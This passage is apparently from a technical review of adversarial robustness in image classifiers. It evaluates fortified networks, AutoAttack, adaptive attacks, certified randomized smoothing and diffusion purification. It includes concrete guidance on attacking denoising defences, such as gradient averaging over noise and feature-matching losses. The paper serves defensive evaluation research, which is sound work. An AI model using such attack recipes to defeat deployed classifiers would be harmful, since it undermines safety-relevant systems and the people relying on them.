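Only the network trained with LLR, the regulariser that had also beaten denoising blocks on ImageNet, kept its reported accuracy under AutoAttack. It had originally been tested with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. PGD training lost three points, a small drop compared with those of most defences that had claimed to beat it. The network at the top of the table led because it was trained on more data, and it used no denoising.

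The last row, a k-winners-take-all network, matters most for hidden-layer defences. The network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch many units on or off. FAB failed on every image the network had classified correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 40.0% accuracy. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.4%, so modifying hidden states had made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

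Square Attack was also the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. One of these, Wong and colleagues' network trained on FGSM from random starts, was 88.77% accurate under PGD but 82.93% accurate under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. The MNIST gains in the fortified-networks preprint came from FGSM training without random starts, and a gain of one or two points there could easily disappear under a gradient-free attack.

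### RobustBench and its critics

RobustBench, a public ranking launched in 2020, made AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 the usual benchmark. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) reported in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the leading scores were then around 60%, and objected that the attack is unrealistically strong and easy to notice.

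On CIFAR-10, only 0.33% of AutoAttack's attempts both fooled the classifier and escaped a simple detector trained on the frequency patterns in a network's feature maps. The figure was 47.0% for DeepFool and 40.7% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner try to keep the perturbation small, while most of AutoAttack's components can use the whole perturbation budget.

This is a fair point about which attacks a real system is likely to face, but it is less relevant to AutoAttack as a test of a denoiser. Robust accuracy depends on whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, and a detectable example still counts. The classifier also had no adversarial training, and none of the attacks tried to evade the detector, so the comparison has the same gap as the early tests of reconstruction error as an alarm.

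### Attacks designed for one defence

By 2020, designers tested almost every new defence against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had passed such a test. Its attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

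A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Lamb and colleagues made this mistake when they used BPDA on fortified layers, whose own gradients work well.

Tramèr and colleagues recommended attacking the whole defence at once if it is differentiable, and adding extra terms to the loss only when needed. If a complicated defence depends mainly on one or two components, the attack can concentrate on those. They also recommended using a consistent loss, in which a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Many designers had used inconsistent losses, with which even a perfect optimiser might not have found an adversarial example.

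They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were weaker than adversarial training alone, although designers often claim that the combination is stronger than either part. This happens because the defence weakens the attack used in training, the same reason Athalye and colleagues had given for thermometer encoding. The finding is directly relevant to fortified networks. One example is ME-Net, which has a random component. With adversarial training, it kept 26.3% accuracy in Croce and Hein's test, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network, although the two networks differ in other ways too.

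The two groups disagreed about how far testing can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues held that adaptive attacks always need tuning by hand. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, but they described AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. The positions are compatible in practice, because a low score under AutoAttack is enough to show that a defence is weak, and researchers have reason to design an adaptive attack when the score is high.

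### How to attack a fortified network

An attack on a fortified network should start with ordinary backpropagation through every layer and autoencoder. BPDA is at most an extra check, since it was far weaker than ordinary PGD on Lamb and colleagues' network C.

To deal with the noise inside the autoencoders, the attacker should average the gradient over several draws at each step:

g = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x + δ; nᵢ)

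where nᵢ is the i-th draw for all the fortified layers together. Croce and Hein used m = 20 for networks with random parts, and had Square Attack judge each change by its average effect over 20 passes. They left out FAB, because it stops right at the decision boundary, where a new draw of noise can undo the change of class. They also repeated the evaluation five times and reported the mean. Running standard AutoAttack on a fortified network with its noise switched on would therefore be the wrong test.

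Averaging over 20 noise draws at each of 100 steps takes 2,000 gradient computations per image, and ten random starts raise that to 20,000. Lamb and colleagues' longest attack needed 200. Switching the noise off, as they did, is a first approximation that takes less computation.

The attacker should also vary the loss. A scale-free loss with each wrong class as a target covers the network's output, but the autoencoders offer another target. In a feature-matching attack, the attacker picks a clean image x* from a different class and tries to reproduce its hidden state:

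minimise ‖Dₖ(Eₖ(hₖ(x + δ))) − hₖ(x*)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If an attack matches the hidden features of another class, the next layer receives features that look normal for that class. The autoencoder then has nothing to correct, and the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that matching features in this way defeated many defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

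However, feature matching is not a consistent loss. In the earlier example, the next layer computes the score z₁ − 2z₂ − 1.2. If the target state is (0, 0), the state (1.3, 0) is 1.3 away from it and scores 0.1, so the network still classifies the image correctly. The state (1.5, 0.3) is further away, at 1.53, but scores −0.3 and is misclassified. An attack that only minimises the distance would favour (1.3, 0), which is harmless. It is safer to use feature matching to find a promising starting point and then switch to a loss on the logits.

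Finally, a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack should fail on nearly every image where the gradient attacks fail. If it succeeds on many of those images, the autoencoders are masking gradients. The evaluation also has to run the same attacks on the capacity-matched baseline, because AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of almost every network and only the difference in accuracy between the defended network and the baseline measures what denoising adds.

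### How much of a perturbation must a denoiser remove?

No autoencoder removes a perturbation completely. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, measured how much damage the remaining perturbation can do. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-152 on 10,000 ImageNet images, then deleted known parts of each perturbation. This simulates a denoiser better than any real one, because it never damages the underlying image.

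Randomly deleting half of an FGSM perturbation in pixel space barely changed accuracy at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Deleting 80% at 8/255 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. Random noise had no obvious effect at any size tested, so the remaining perturbation did its damage through its direction rather than its size.

The perturbations were also redundant across frequencies. Niu and colleagues split each perturbation into four bands, one coarse and three containing finer detail. After a PGD attack, deleting any single band left accuracy between 0% and 18%, depending on the band and the perturbation budget. Deleting the coarse band and two of the fine ones raised it to 70–72%. A filter that removes only fine detail, as many denoisers do, therefore leaves the attack effective.

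Their third experiment comes closest to hidden-layer denoising. They passed the clean and adversarial images through the encoder of a separate autoencoder, took the difference between the two codes, and set randomly chosen channels of that difference to zero. For PGD, zeroing a quarter of the difference had almost no effect. Zeroing 75% raised accuracy to about 48%, which is 31 points below clean accuracy.

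This can be roughly related to L_adv in the fortified network's loss. Setting 75% of a vector's entries to zero at random removes, on average, 75% of its squared length. An autoencoder that reduced L_adv to a quarter of its undenoised value would leave a residue of about the same relative size. So many errors can remain even after a large fall in L_adv, at least in an ordinary classifier.

Imperfect denoising should be much more useful when the classifier has been adversarially trained. Niu and colleagues tested a network without adversarial training because they were studying defences that clean the input of an existing network without retraining it. Suppose an image's score in such a network is 1 above the decision boundary and the full perturbation lowers it by 10. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a denoiser that removes 75% of the perturbation leaves a drop of 2.5, and the network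 still misclassifies the image. In an adversarially trained network, the same perturbation budget might lower the score by only 2. The denoiser would reduce that drop to 0.5, and the network would classify the image correctly. This fits Lamb and colleagues' acknowledgement that they had seen gains only when they combined denoising with adversarial training.

A trained autoencoder does not delete entries at random, as this experiment did, and may do better by removing the most harmful ones. But the experiment also fixed the attack before deleting entries. A white-box attacker would look for perturbations whose most harmful part survives the denoiser, so the 48% figure could make the defence look better than it is.

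The codes also came from an autoencoder trained to rebuild images, not from the classifier's own layers. Niu and colleagues noticed that the attack left obvious noise in the classifier's feature maps, as Xie and colleagues had seen, but not in the autoencoder's. Perturbations may therefore be easier to recognise in the classifier's hidden layers. These layers are also closer to the output, so fewer layers can amplify any perturbation that remains after denoising.

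### Feature modules under AutoAttack

Later designers of hidden-layer defences mostly stopped trying to reconstruct a clean state and instead tried to separate good activations from bad ones. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, argued that switching off the bad ones wastes information. Their module, FSR, splits a feature map into activations that help the network predict correctly and activations that cause errors under attack. A small extra network then adjusts the second group so that it can also contribute to a correct prediction.

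The gains were modest even in the designers' own tests. Kim and colleagues added FSR to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy against an ensemble of attacks rose from 22.46% to 22.95%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 59.25% to 58.23%.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) re-ran FSR and several other modules under AutoAttack, alongside their own module, A3. CAS and CIFS suppress channels that seem to carry the attack. FPCM rebalances the high and low frequencies in a feature map, and FTA2C extends FSR by aligning the features of adversarial images with those of clean ones. A3 learns a mask over the channels and scales the activations down by different amounts. During training, it also scales them up to show the network what to avoid.

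The table shows how many percentage points each module added to the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network alone scored 49.12% under 20-step PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack.

| Module | Gain under PGD | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.90 | −0.88 |
| CIFS | 2.18 | −0.63 |
| FPCM | 0.80 | 1.86 |
| FSR | 2.33 | 1.64 |
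| FTA2C | 2.91 | 1.14 |
| A3 | 9.54 | 3.00 |

Both modules that suppress channels appear to help under PGD but do harm under AutoAttack. FSR keeps most of its gain in this comparison, but not in every setting. Across two CIFAR datasets, two network designs and three kinds of adversarial training, its gain under AutoAttack ranges from −1.8 to 1.6 points and averages 0.3. FSR also adds 1.26 million parameters to ResNet-18's 11.17 million, and the comparison has no baseline with ordinary layers of the same size. Such a small average gain could come from the extra capacity or from chance.

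FTA2C aligns adversarial features with clean ones, which is close to what L_adv does. In the table, it beats FSR by half a point under PGD and loses to it by half a point under AutoAttack. With TRADES, a different form of adversarial training, it beat FSR by 1.2 points under AutoAttack. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show whether a clean target helps.

A3's results are the clearest reason for caution about the fortified networks' best results. Its gain of 9.5 points under PGD is similar to the 9.3 to 10.8 points that Lamb and colleagues measured on small CIFAR-10 networks, also with PGD. Under AutoAttack, A3 lost more than two thirds of its gain. Much of that drop seems to come from the choice of objective, because a 30-step attack using the Carlini–Wagner loss had already cut the gain to 4.1 points. A module that rescales activations can change the scale of the logits,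 and cross-entropy is sensitive to that scale. Nobody knows whether fortified layers have the same effect, but a few hours of testing with AutoAttack would probably settle it.

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested a network that had trained with A3 but had the module switched off at test time:

| Network | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| Trained with A3, switched off for testing | 51.56 | 46.72 |
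| Trained and tested with A3 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

Under AutoAttack, 2.44 points of the 3.00-point gain remained after A3 was removed, so the module had mainly helped the rest of the network learn better weights. Correcting the activations at test time added seven points under PGD but only about half a point under AutoAttack. Ladder networks, which denoise only during training, had worked in a similar way. Lamb and colleagues published no removal test for fortified layers. Such a test would help separate the autoencoders' corrections from their effect on the layers below.

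A3's remaining gain looks real because it appeared in all twelve CIFAR comparisons, ranging from 1.0 to 4.3 points. But Gonçalves and colleagues designed the module they were testing, and their tables don't include the spread between training runs. The formula for the module's mask also includes random draws. If these stay active at test time, the right attack to use would be the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences.

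### Denoisers tested without the denoiser

Some recent denoisers still process the input before it reaches the classifier. Like the 2017 competition winner, they perform best against attacks computed without the denoiser.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, trained a denoiser that cleans the image but takes its loss from inside the classifier, as Liao and colleagues' had done. For each image they took the channels of the last convolutional layer and multiplied each one by its weight for the predicted class. These products, the class activation features, show how strongly each channel supports the prediction. Zhou and colleagues made training examples by pushing the features as far as possible from their clean values within a budget of 8/255. The denoiser then learned to bring them back:

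L = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(C(x̃))‖₂

where x̃ is the perturbed image, C is the denoiser and Φ gives the class activation features. A second loss, from a GAN-style discriminator, kept the cleaned images realistic. Neither step used the true labels.

On CIFAR-10 the denoiser reduced the error to 12.79% under PGD and 11.80% under AutoAttack, but both attacks targeted the classifier without its denoiser. Errors this low would be extraordinary under a white-box attack. Adversarial training had an error of 30.61% in the same AutoAttack comparison, far below its usual level, presumably because the adversarial examples came from a different network.

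Running PGD through the denoiser and classifier together raised the error to 95.18%. With Liao and colleagues' denoiser, retrained for the comparison, the error was 98.13%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with full knowledge of the denoiser could destroy its protection. They also tried BPDA, but the error was only 51.25% after 20 steps. BPDA was much weaker than PGD, as it was on network C, and reporting only the BPDA result would have made the defence look half successful.

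Three papers from 2025 and 2026 on autoencoder or denoising defences report no attacks that differentiate through the denoiser. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* used no gradient attacks. It perturbed images with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, and trained its autoencoder only on clean images. The noise reduced the detector's mean average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1, from 0.289 to 0.164. The autoencoder raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. The paper notes that it did not consider an attacker who knows about the autoencoder.

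*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* tested its radio-signal denoiser against ten-step PGD and ten-step AutoAttack. At the same budget, the defended system scored 42.30% under PGD and 46.73% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes an improved form of PGD, so the system should normally score lower under AutoAttack. The higher score makes sense if both attacks targeted only the classifier, because AutoAttack might then stop at perturbations that barely fool the classifier, which would be the easiest for the denoiser to remove. The method's reported advantage over adversarial training is therefore not evidence of white-box robustness.

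Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, defended a classifier that chooses the best of 128 radio beams from 13 signal-strength measurements. A variational autoencoder first cleans the measurements by encoding them as a probability distribution and decoding a random sample from it. They label the attack white-box in the results table but describe the attacker in the text as "blind to the defense". The attack takes a single step along the classifier's gradient, and they trained the autoencoder on perturbations of the same kind.

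Without an attack, the network picked the right beam 90.3% of the time. The strongest attack in the table cut this to 4.7%. The autoencoder raised accuracy to 72.4%, or to 85.4% when Khan and colleagues trained it jointly with the classifier. At that strength, the perturbation has the same Euclidean length as the vector of measurements. If readings near zero count as valid, an attacker could therefore cancel the measurements and leave the network no information for choosing a beam. No defence could then choose the right beam 85.4% of the time unless one beam was right at least that often.

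## 2019 to 2026: Denoisers with guarantees and diffusion denoisers

Every robust accuracy reported so far is an upper bound. Some researchers have instead used random noise to prove lower bounds, which no attack within a stated distance can break. Their methods came to rely on denoisers. The best of these are diffusion models, which generate images from noise. Researchers have also used diffusion models to revive the older idea of cleaning each image before classifying it, but this approach has no guarantee.

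### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image:

1. Make many copies of the image x, and add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Classify every copy with f.
3. Return the class that f chose most often.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the result. If f gives the winning class with probability p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

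R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that still gets a share p of the noisy copies right. Its decision boundary is flat, perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation, and a distance R from x. Suppose the attacker in the example moves the image 0.4 towards this boundary. The centre of the noisy copies is then 0.24 from the boundary, or 0.48 standard deviations, so 68% of the copies still fall on the correct side. The vote is tied only once the attacker has moved the image 0.64. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well.

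There is no formula for a neural network's p, so the defender estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender chooses in advance. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and on 12% at a radius of 3.0. These L2 distances are small compared with the L∞ budgets in earlier sections. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. If every value of a 224 × 224 ImageNet image changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

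### Noise inside the network

Fortified layers also add Gaussian noise, but to hidden states, so the theorem certifies a radius in hidden space. The attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers may turn a small pixel change into a large change in the hidden state. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) shows how to convert the hidden radius into an input radius. If the earlier layers stretch a perturbation by at most a factor of L, their Lipschitz constant, then a hidden radius R guarantees an input radius of R/L. Without a bound on L, there is no guarantee for the image. The paper's method uses layers that preserve length, so L = 1.

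PixelDP, which Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, had already dealt with this problem. Differential privacy is a way of adding noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. The noise has standard deviation

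σ = Δ · L_att · √(2 ln(1.25/b)) / a

where L_att is the size of attack to resist, Δ is the sensitivity of the layers before the noise (the largest factor by which they can stretch a perturbation), and a and b set the strictness of the privacy guarantee. The network averages its class scores over many draws of noise. It certifies a prediction if the winning class's average score exceeds e²ᵃ times that of every other class, plus (1 + eᵃ)b. In practice it uses confidence bounds on the averages.

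This condition is stricter than necessary. With noise of 0.5 on the pixels and average scores of 0.75 and 0.2 for the top two classes, the largest radius it certifies, over all choices of a and b, is about 0.11. If those scores are each class's probability of winning a vote, Cohen and colleagues' general formula certifies a radius of 0.38.

For a single linear layer and L2 distances, Δ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, and a ReLU does not increase it. For several layers, Lecuyer and colleagues multiplied the individual bounds, but the resulting bound becomes looser with every layer, and this method does not work with batch normalisation. They therefore recommended adding the noise early. The guarantee extends to everything after the noise, provided that no skip connection carries information around the noise.

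Training also tends to increase Δ and destroy the certificate, because if the layers before the noise double their output, the same noise does half as much harm. Lecuyer and colleagues prevented this by constraining the weights throughout training. The same pressure exists in a fortified network, although its reconstruction losses favour smaller hidden states.

PixelDP's ImageNet version resembles a fortified layer. It adds noise after the first convolution of a small convolutional autoencoder with tied weights, but the autoencoder sits in front of a pretrained classifier rather than inside it. PixelDP certified about 60% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.1 with this version.

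A fortified network already meets one of PixelDP's conditions, because the next layer receives only the output of the noisy autoencoder. It would also need a bound on the sensitivity of the layers below its first autoencoder, a vote or average over many passes, and much more noise. With the published σ of 0.01 and p = 0.9, the hidden radius is 0.0128. Even if the earlier layers did not amplify perturbations, this radius would cover a change of only 0.06 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, on the 0-to-255 scale.

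Adding noise to the pixels avoids the problem because no layers come before the noise. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in sensitivity limits, points out that smoothing imposes such a limit by averaging, so Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, whatever the base classifier. Inference requires more computation as the number of noise samples grows.

### Denoised smoothing

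Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so their p is low and smoothing certifies almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (*Denoised Smoothing*, 2020) instead kept a pretrained classifier and put a denoiser in front of it, so each vote became f(D(x + noise)). On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Certified accuracy was 31% when they could not use the classifier's gradients and trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers.

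Early input denoisers had the same layout and failed under white-box attack, but the guarantee here comes from the vote and holds however badly the denoiser performs. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise well enough to keep p high, and doesn't have to detect adversarial perturbations. A loss like L_rec is therefore enough, without a term like L_adv.

On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues got higher certified accuracy by training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's prediction on the clean image than by minimising squared reconstruction error. Liao and colleagues had also found that reconstruction was not the best training target.

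Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model, which learns to remove noise at many levels. The model trains on images of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α falls as the noise level rises. To match smoothing noise of standard deviation σ, Carlini and colleagues chose the level where σ² = (1 − α)/α and multiplied the noisy image by √α. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8.

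They applied the denoiser only once, and their classifiers were more accurate this way than with several steps. Generating a picture from pure noise takes many steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little back. When the image already exists, the added noise can only destroy information. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra steps increase the variance of the predictions.

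The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at four L2 radii:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 16 | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Denoised smoothing | 33 | 14 | – | – |
| Best earlier result at each radius | 57 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The diffusion denoiser gained 14 points at a radius of 0.5 but fell 10 points behind at 3.0. Some of the gain must come from the classifier, a much larger model that scores 88.6% on clean images. The comparison on CIFAR-10 is fairer because one earlier method also used extra data. That method trained the classifier on adversarial examples made against its smoothed version and certified 63.4% at a radius of 0.5. The diffusion denoiser certified 63.0% with an off-the-shelf classifier and 65.5% after fine-tuning.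 At a radius of 1.0, adversarial training certified 39.6% and the diffusion denoiser 35.5%. A very good denoiser can therefore roughly replace adversarial training in this setting, but it is not clearly better.

Later work has mostly changed other parts of the system to suit the denoiser. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after denoising and outperforms eight baselines. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) shows that the base network's Lipschitz constant affects both the smoothed classifier and the sampling error, and uses this to certify larger radii with pretrained models. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between images but still uses a diffusion denoiser.

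Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, addressed the denoiser's errors. After one denoising step, the image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. This error grows with σ and makes the images differ from those the classifier was trained on. They used PGD-like steps to search for noise that maximised the classifier's loss after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. This set new records for certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

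### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model over many small steps, and classifies the result once, without a vote. At each denoising step, a network estimates the gradient of the log density of noisy images, the same quantity that a denoising autoencoder learns. DiffPure is therefore close to a very large denoising autoencoder, trained at many noise levels and applied repeatedly to the pixels.

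Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the object in the picture. The theorem covers only the noising step, and any perturbation that remains can still influence the neural network that removes the noise.

DiffPure's first results were better than those of adversarial training. With an ordinary classifier, it kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 40.93% with a ResNet-50, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training. It also did better against types of attack not used in adversarial training. When the attacker slightly warped the image, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a network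 trained against L∞ attacks kept 4.8%.

These results depended on gradients that were hard to compute. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate image, and dozens of denoising steps fill a graphics card's memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

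### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shortened version of the purifier, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used the full purifier. They saved each intermediate image outside the graphics card and recomputed one step at a time during backpropagation. This technique, called checkpointing, gives the exact gradient but takes about twice the computing time.

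The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every attack averaged its gradients over 20 random draws:

| Attack | Tested by | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Nie and colleagues | 81.4 |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 70.6 |
| AutoAttack, shortened purifier | Lee and Kim | 63.6 |
| PGD, shortened purifier | Lee and Kim | 46.8 |
| PGD, exact gradients | Du and colleagues | 41.8 |

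The last two figures come from about 500 images each, so the five-point difference between them could be chance, but the drop from 70.6% is too large to be. On ImageNet, an attack using exact gradients reduced accuracy with a ResNet-50 to 22%, though on only 100 images. DiffPure's apparent lead over adversarial training has therefore disappeared on both datasets.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy under attack. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of one diffusion defence from 75.59% to 24.06%, and that of another defence, DISCO, from 47.18% to zero. Du and colleagues tested a purifier based on an energy function, which runs 1,500 small steps per image, and reduced its accuracy from 54.90% to 6.08%. All three higher figures came from BPDA attacks.

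BPDA was also much weaker than ordinary PGD against fortified network C. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's weakness against diffusion purifiers to its use of the identity function as a substitute for them. The purifiers change even clean images substantially, while blurs and JPEG compression leave an image nearly as it was, so the identity function approximates those better. The paper also finds that purification rarely restores the classifier's original response. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purified images end up farther from the clean image than the attacked ones were. Any robustness these purifiers have does not come from undoing the perturbation, which is what L_adv trains a fortified layer to do.

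Even exact gradients require careful programming. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined, including rounding that made the denoiser run at slightly different diffusion times in the forward and backward passes. Some newer purifiers themselves follow a gradient while cleaning the image. An attack on these must also differentiate through that inner gradient, a step that standard software omits by default (*TARO*, 2026).

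### What randomness contributes

Much of DiffPure's measured robustness depends on the randomness of its output. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the defence's exact random draws, and most of the robustness disappeared. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concluded the opposite, because a version with fixed noise kept 67% robustness, compared with 88% for the random version. But later attacks leave only about half that 88%, so the test was probably too weak to settle the question.

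An attacker can also exploit the randomness by submitting the same image repeatedly. If an adversarial image fools one purification in five, a single test will usually count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who submits it ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) criticised single tests for missing this risk. When Kassis and colleagues counted an image as broken if any of several purifications failed, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. *Keep It Real* (2025) reported 14.1% on a similar worst-case measure after 100 steps of PGD.

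This measure heavily penalises any random defence. An image that the system classifies correctly 90% of the time without an attack has a 65% chance of being misclassified at least once in ten tries. Du and colleagues instead averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications of each finished adversarial image, which measures the defence's typical answer. Kassis and colleagues also tried a majority vote and found that it restored part of the robustness to perturbations within the usual budgets. They then defeated the vote with smooth patterns spread over many pixels. These patterns exceed the usual L2 and L∞ budgets, so the resulting near-zero accuracy is not comparable with the figures in the table.

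### Compared with a small autoencoder

| | Fortified layer | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Between layers | On the image | On the image |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Work per image | One pass | 10,000 to 100,000 passes to certify | Dozens of denoising steps |
| Guarantee | None | An L2 radius, with high confidence | None |
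| White-box gradients | Exact and cheap | Cannot change the vote within the radius | Exact but slow |

Diffusion denoisers need far more computation than convolutional autoencoders. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 diffusion model has 50 million parameters, about 240 times as many as a convolutional autoencoder with 204,800 weights. Their system processes 825 noisy images per second, so certifying one picture with 100,000 noisy copies takes two minutes. Kassis and colleagues considered such certificates too computationally demanding for practical use, and too small to cover every change that people would fail to notice.

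A defence can look secure because computing its gradients takes so long. Du and colleagues report that 100 steps of PGD can take several days against DiffPure, and *Keep It Real* used two high-end graphics cards for two days in its successful attack. This slows down researchers more than it protects users, since an attacker may need only one image. The first large correction to DiffPure's accuracy took about a year to appear. Gradients through a fortified layer take little computation, so the same difficulty can't excuse a weak evaluation of that defence.

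Nie and colleagues also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that the combination was more robust than either alone. This is the closest diffusion counterpart to a fortified network, but they measured the gain with adjoint gradients. The main attacks by Lee and Kim and by Du and colleagues were on ordinary classifiers, so their results do not show how much of the gain would remain under those attacks.
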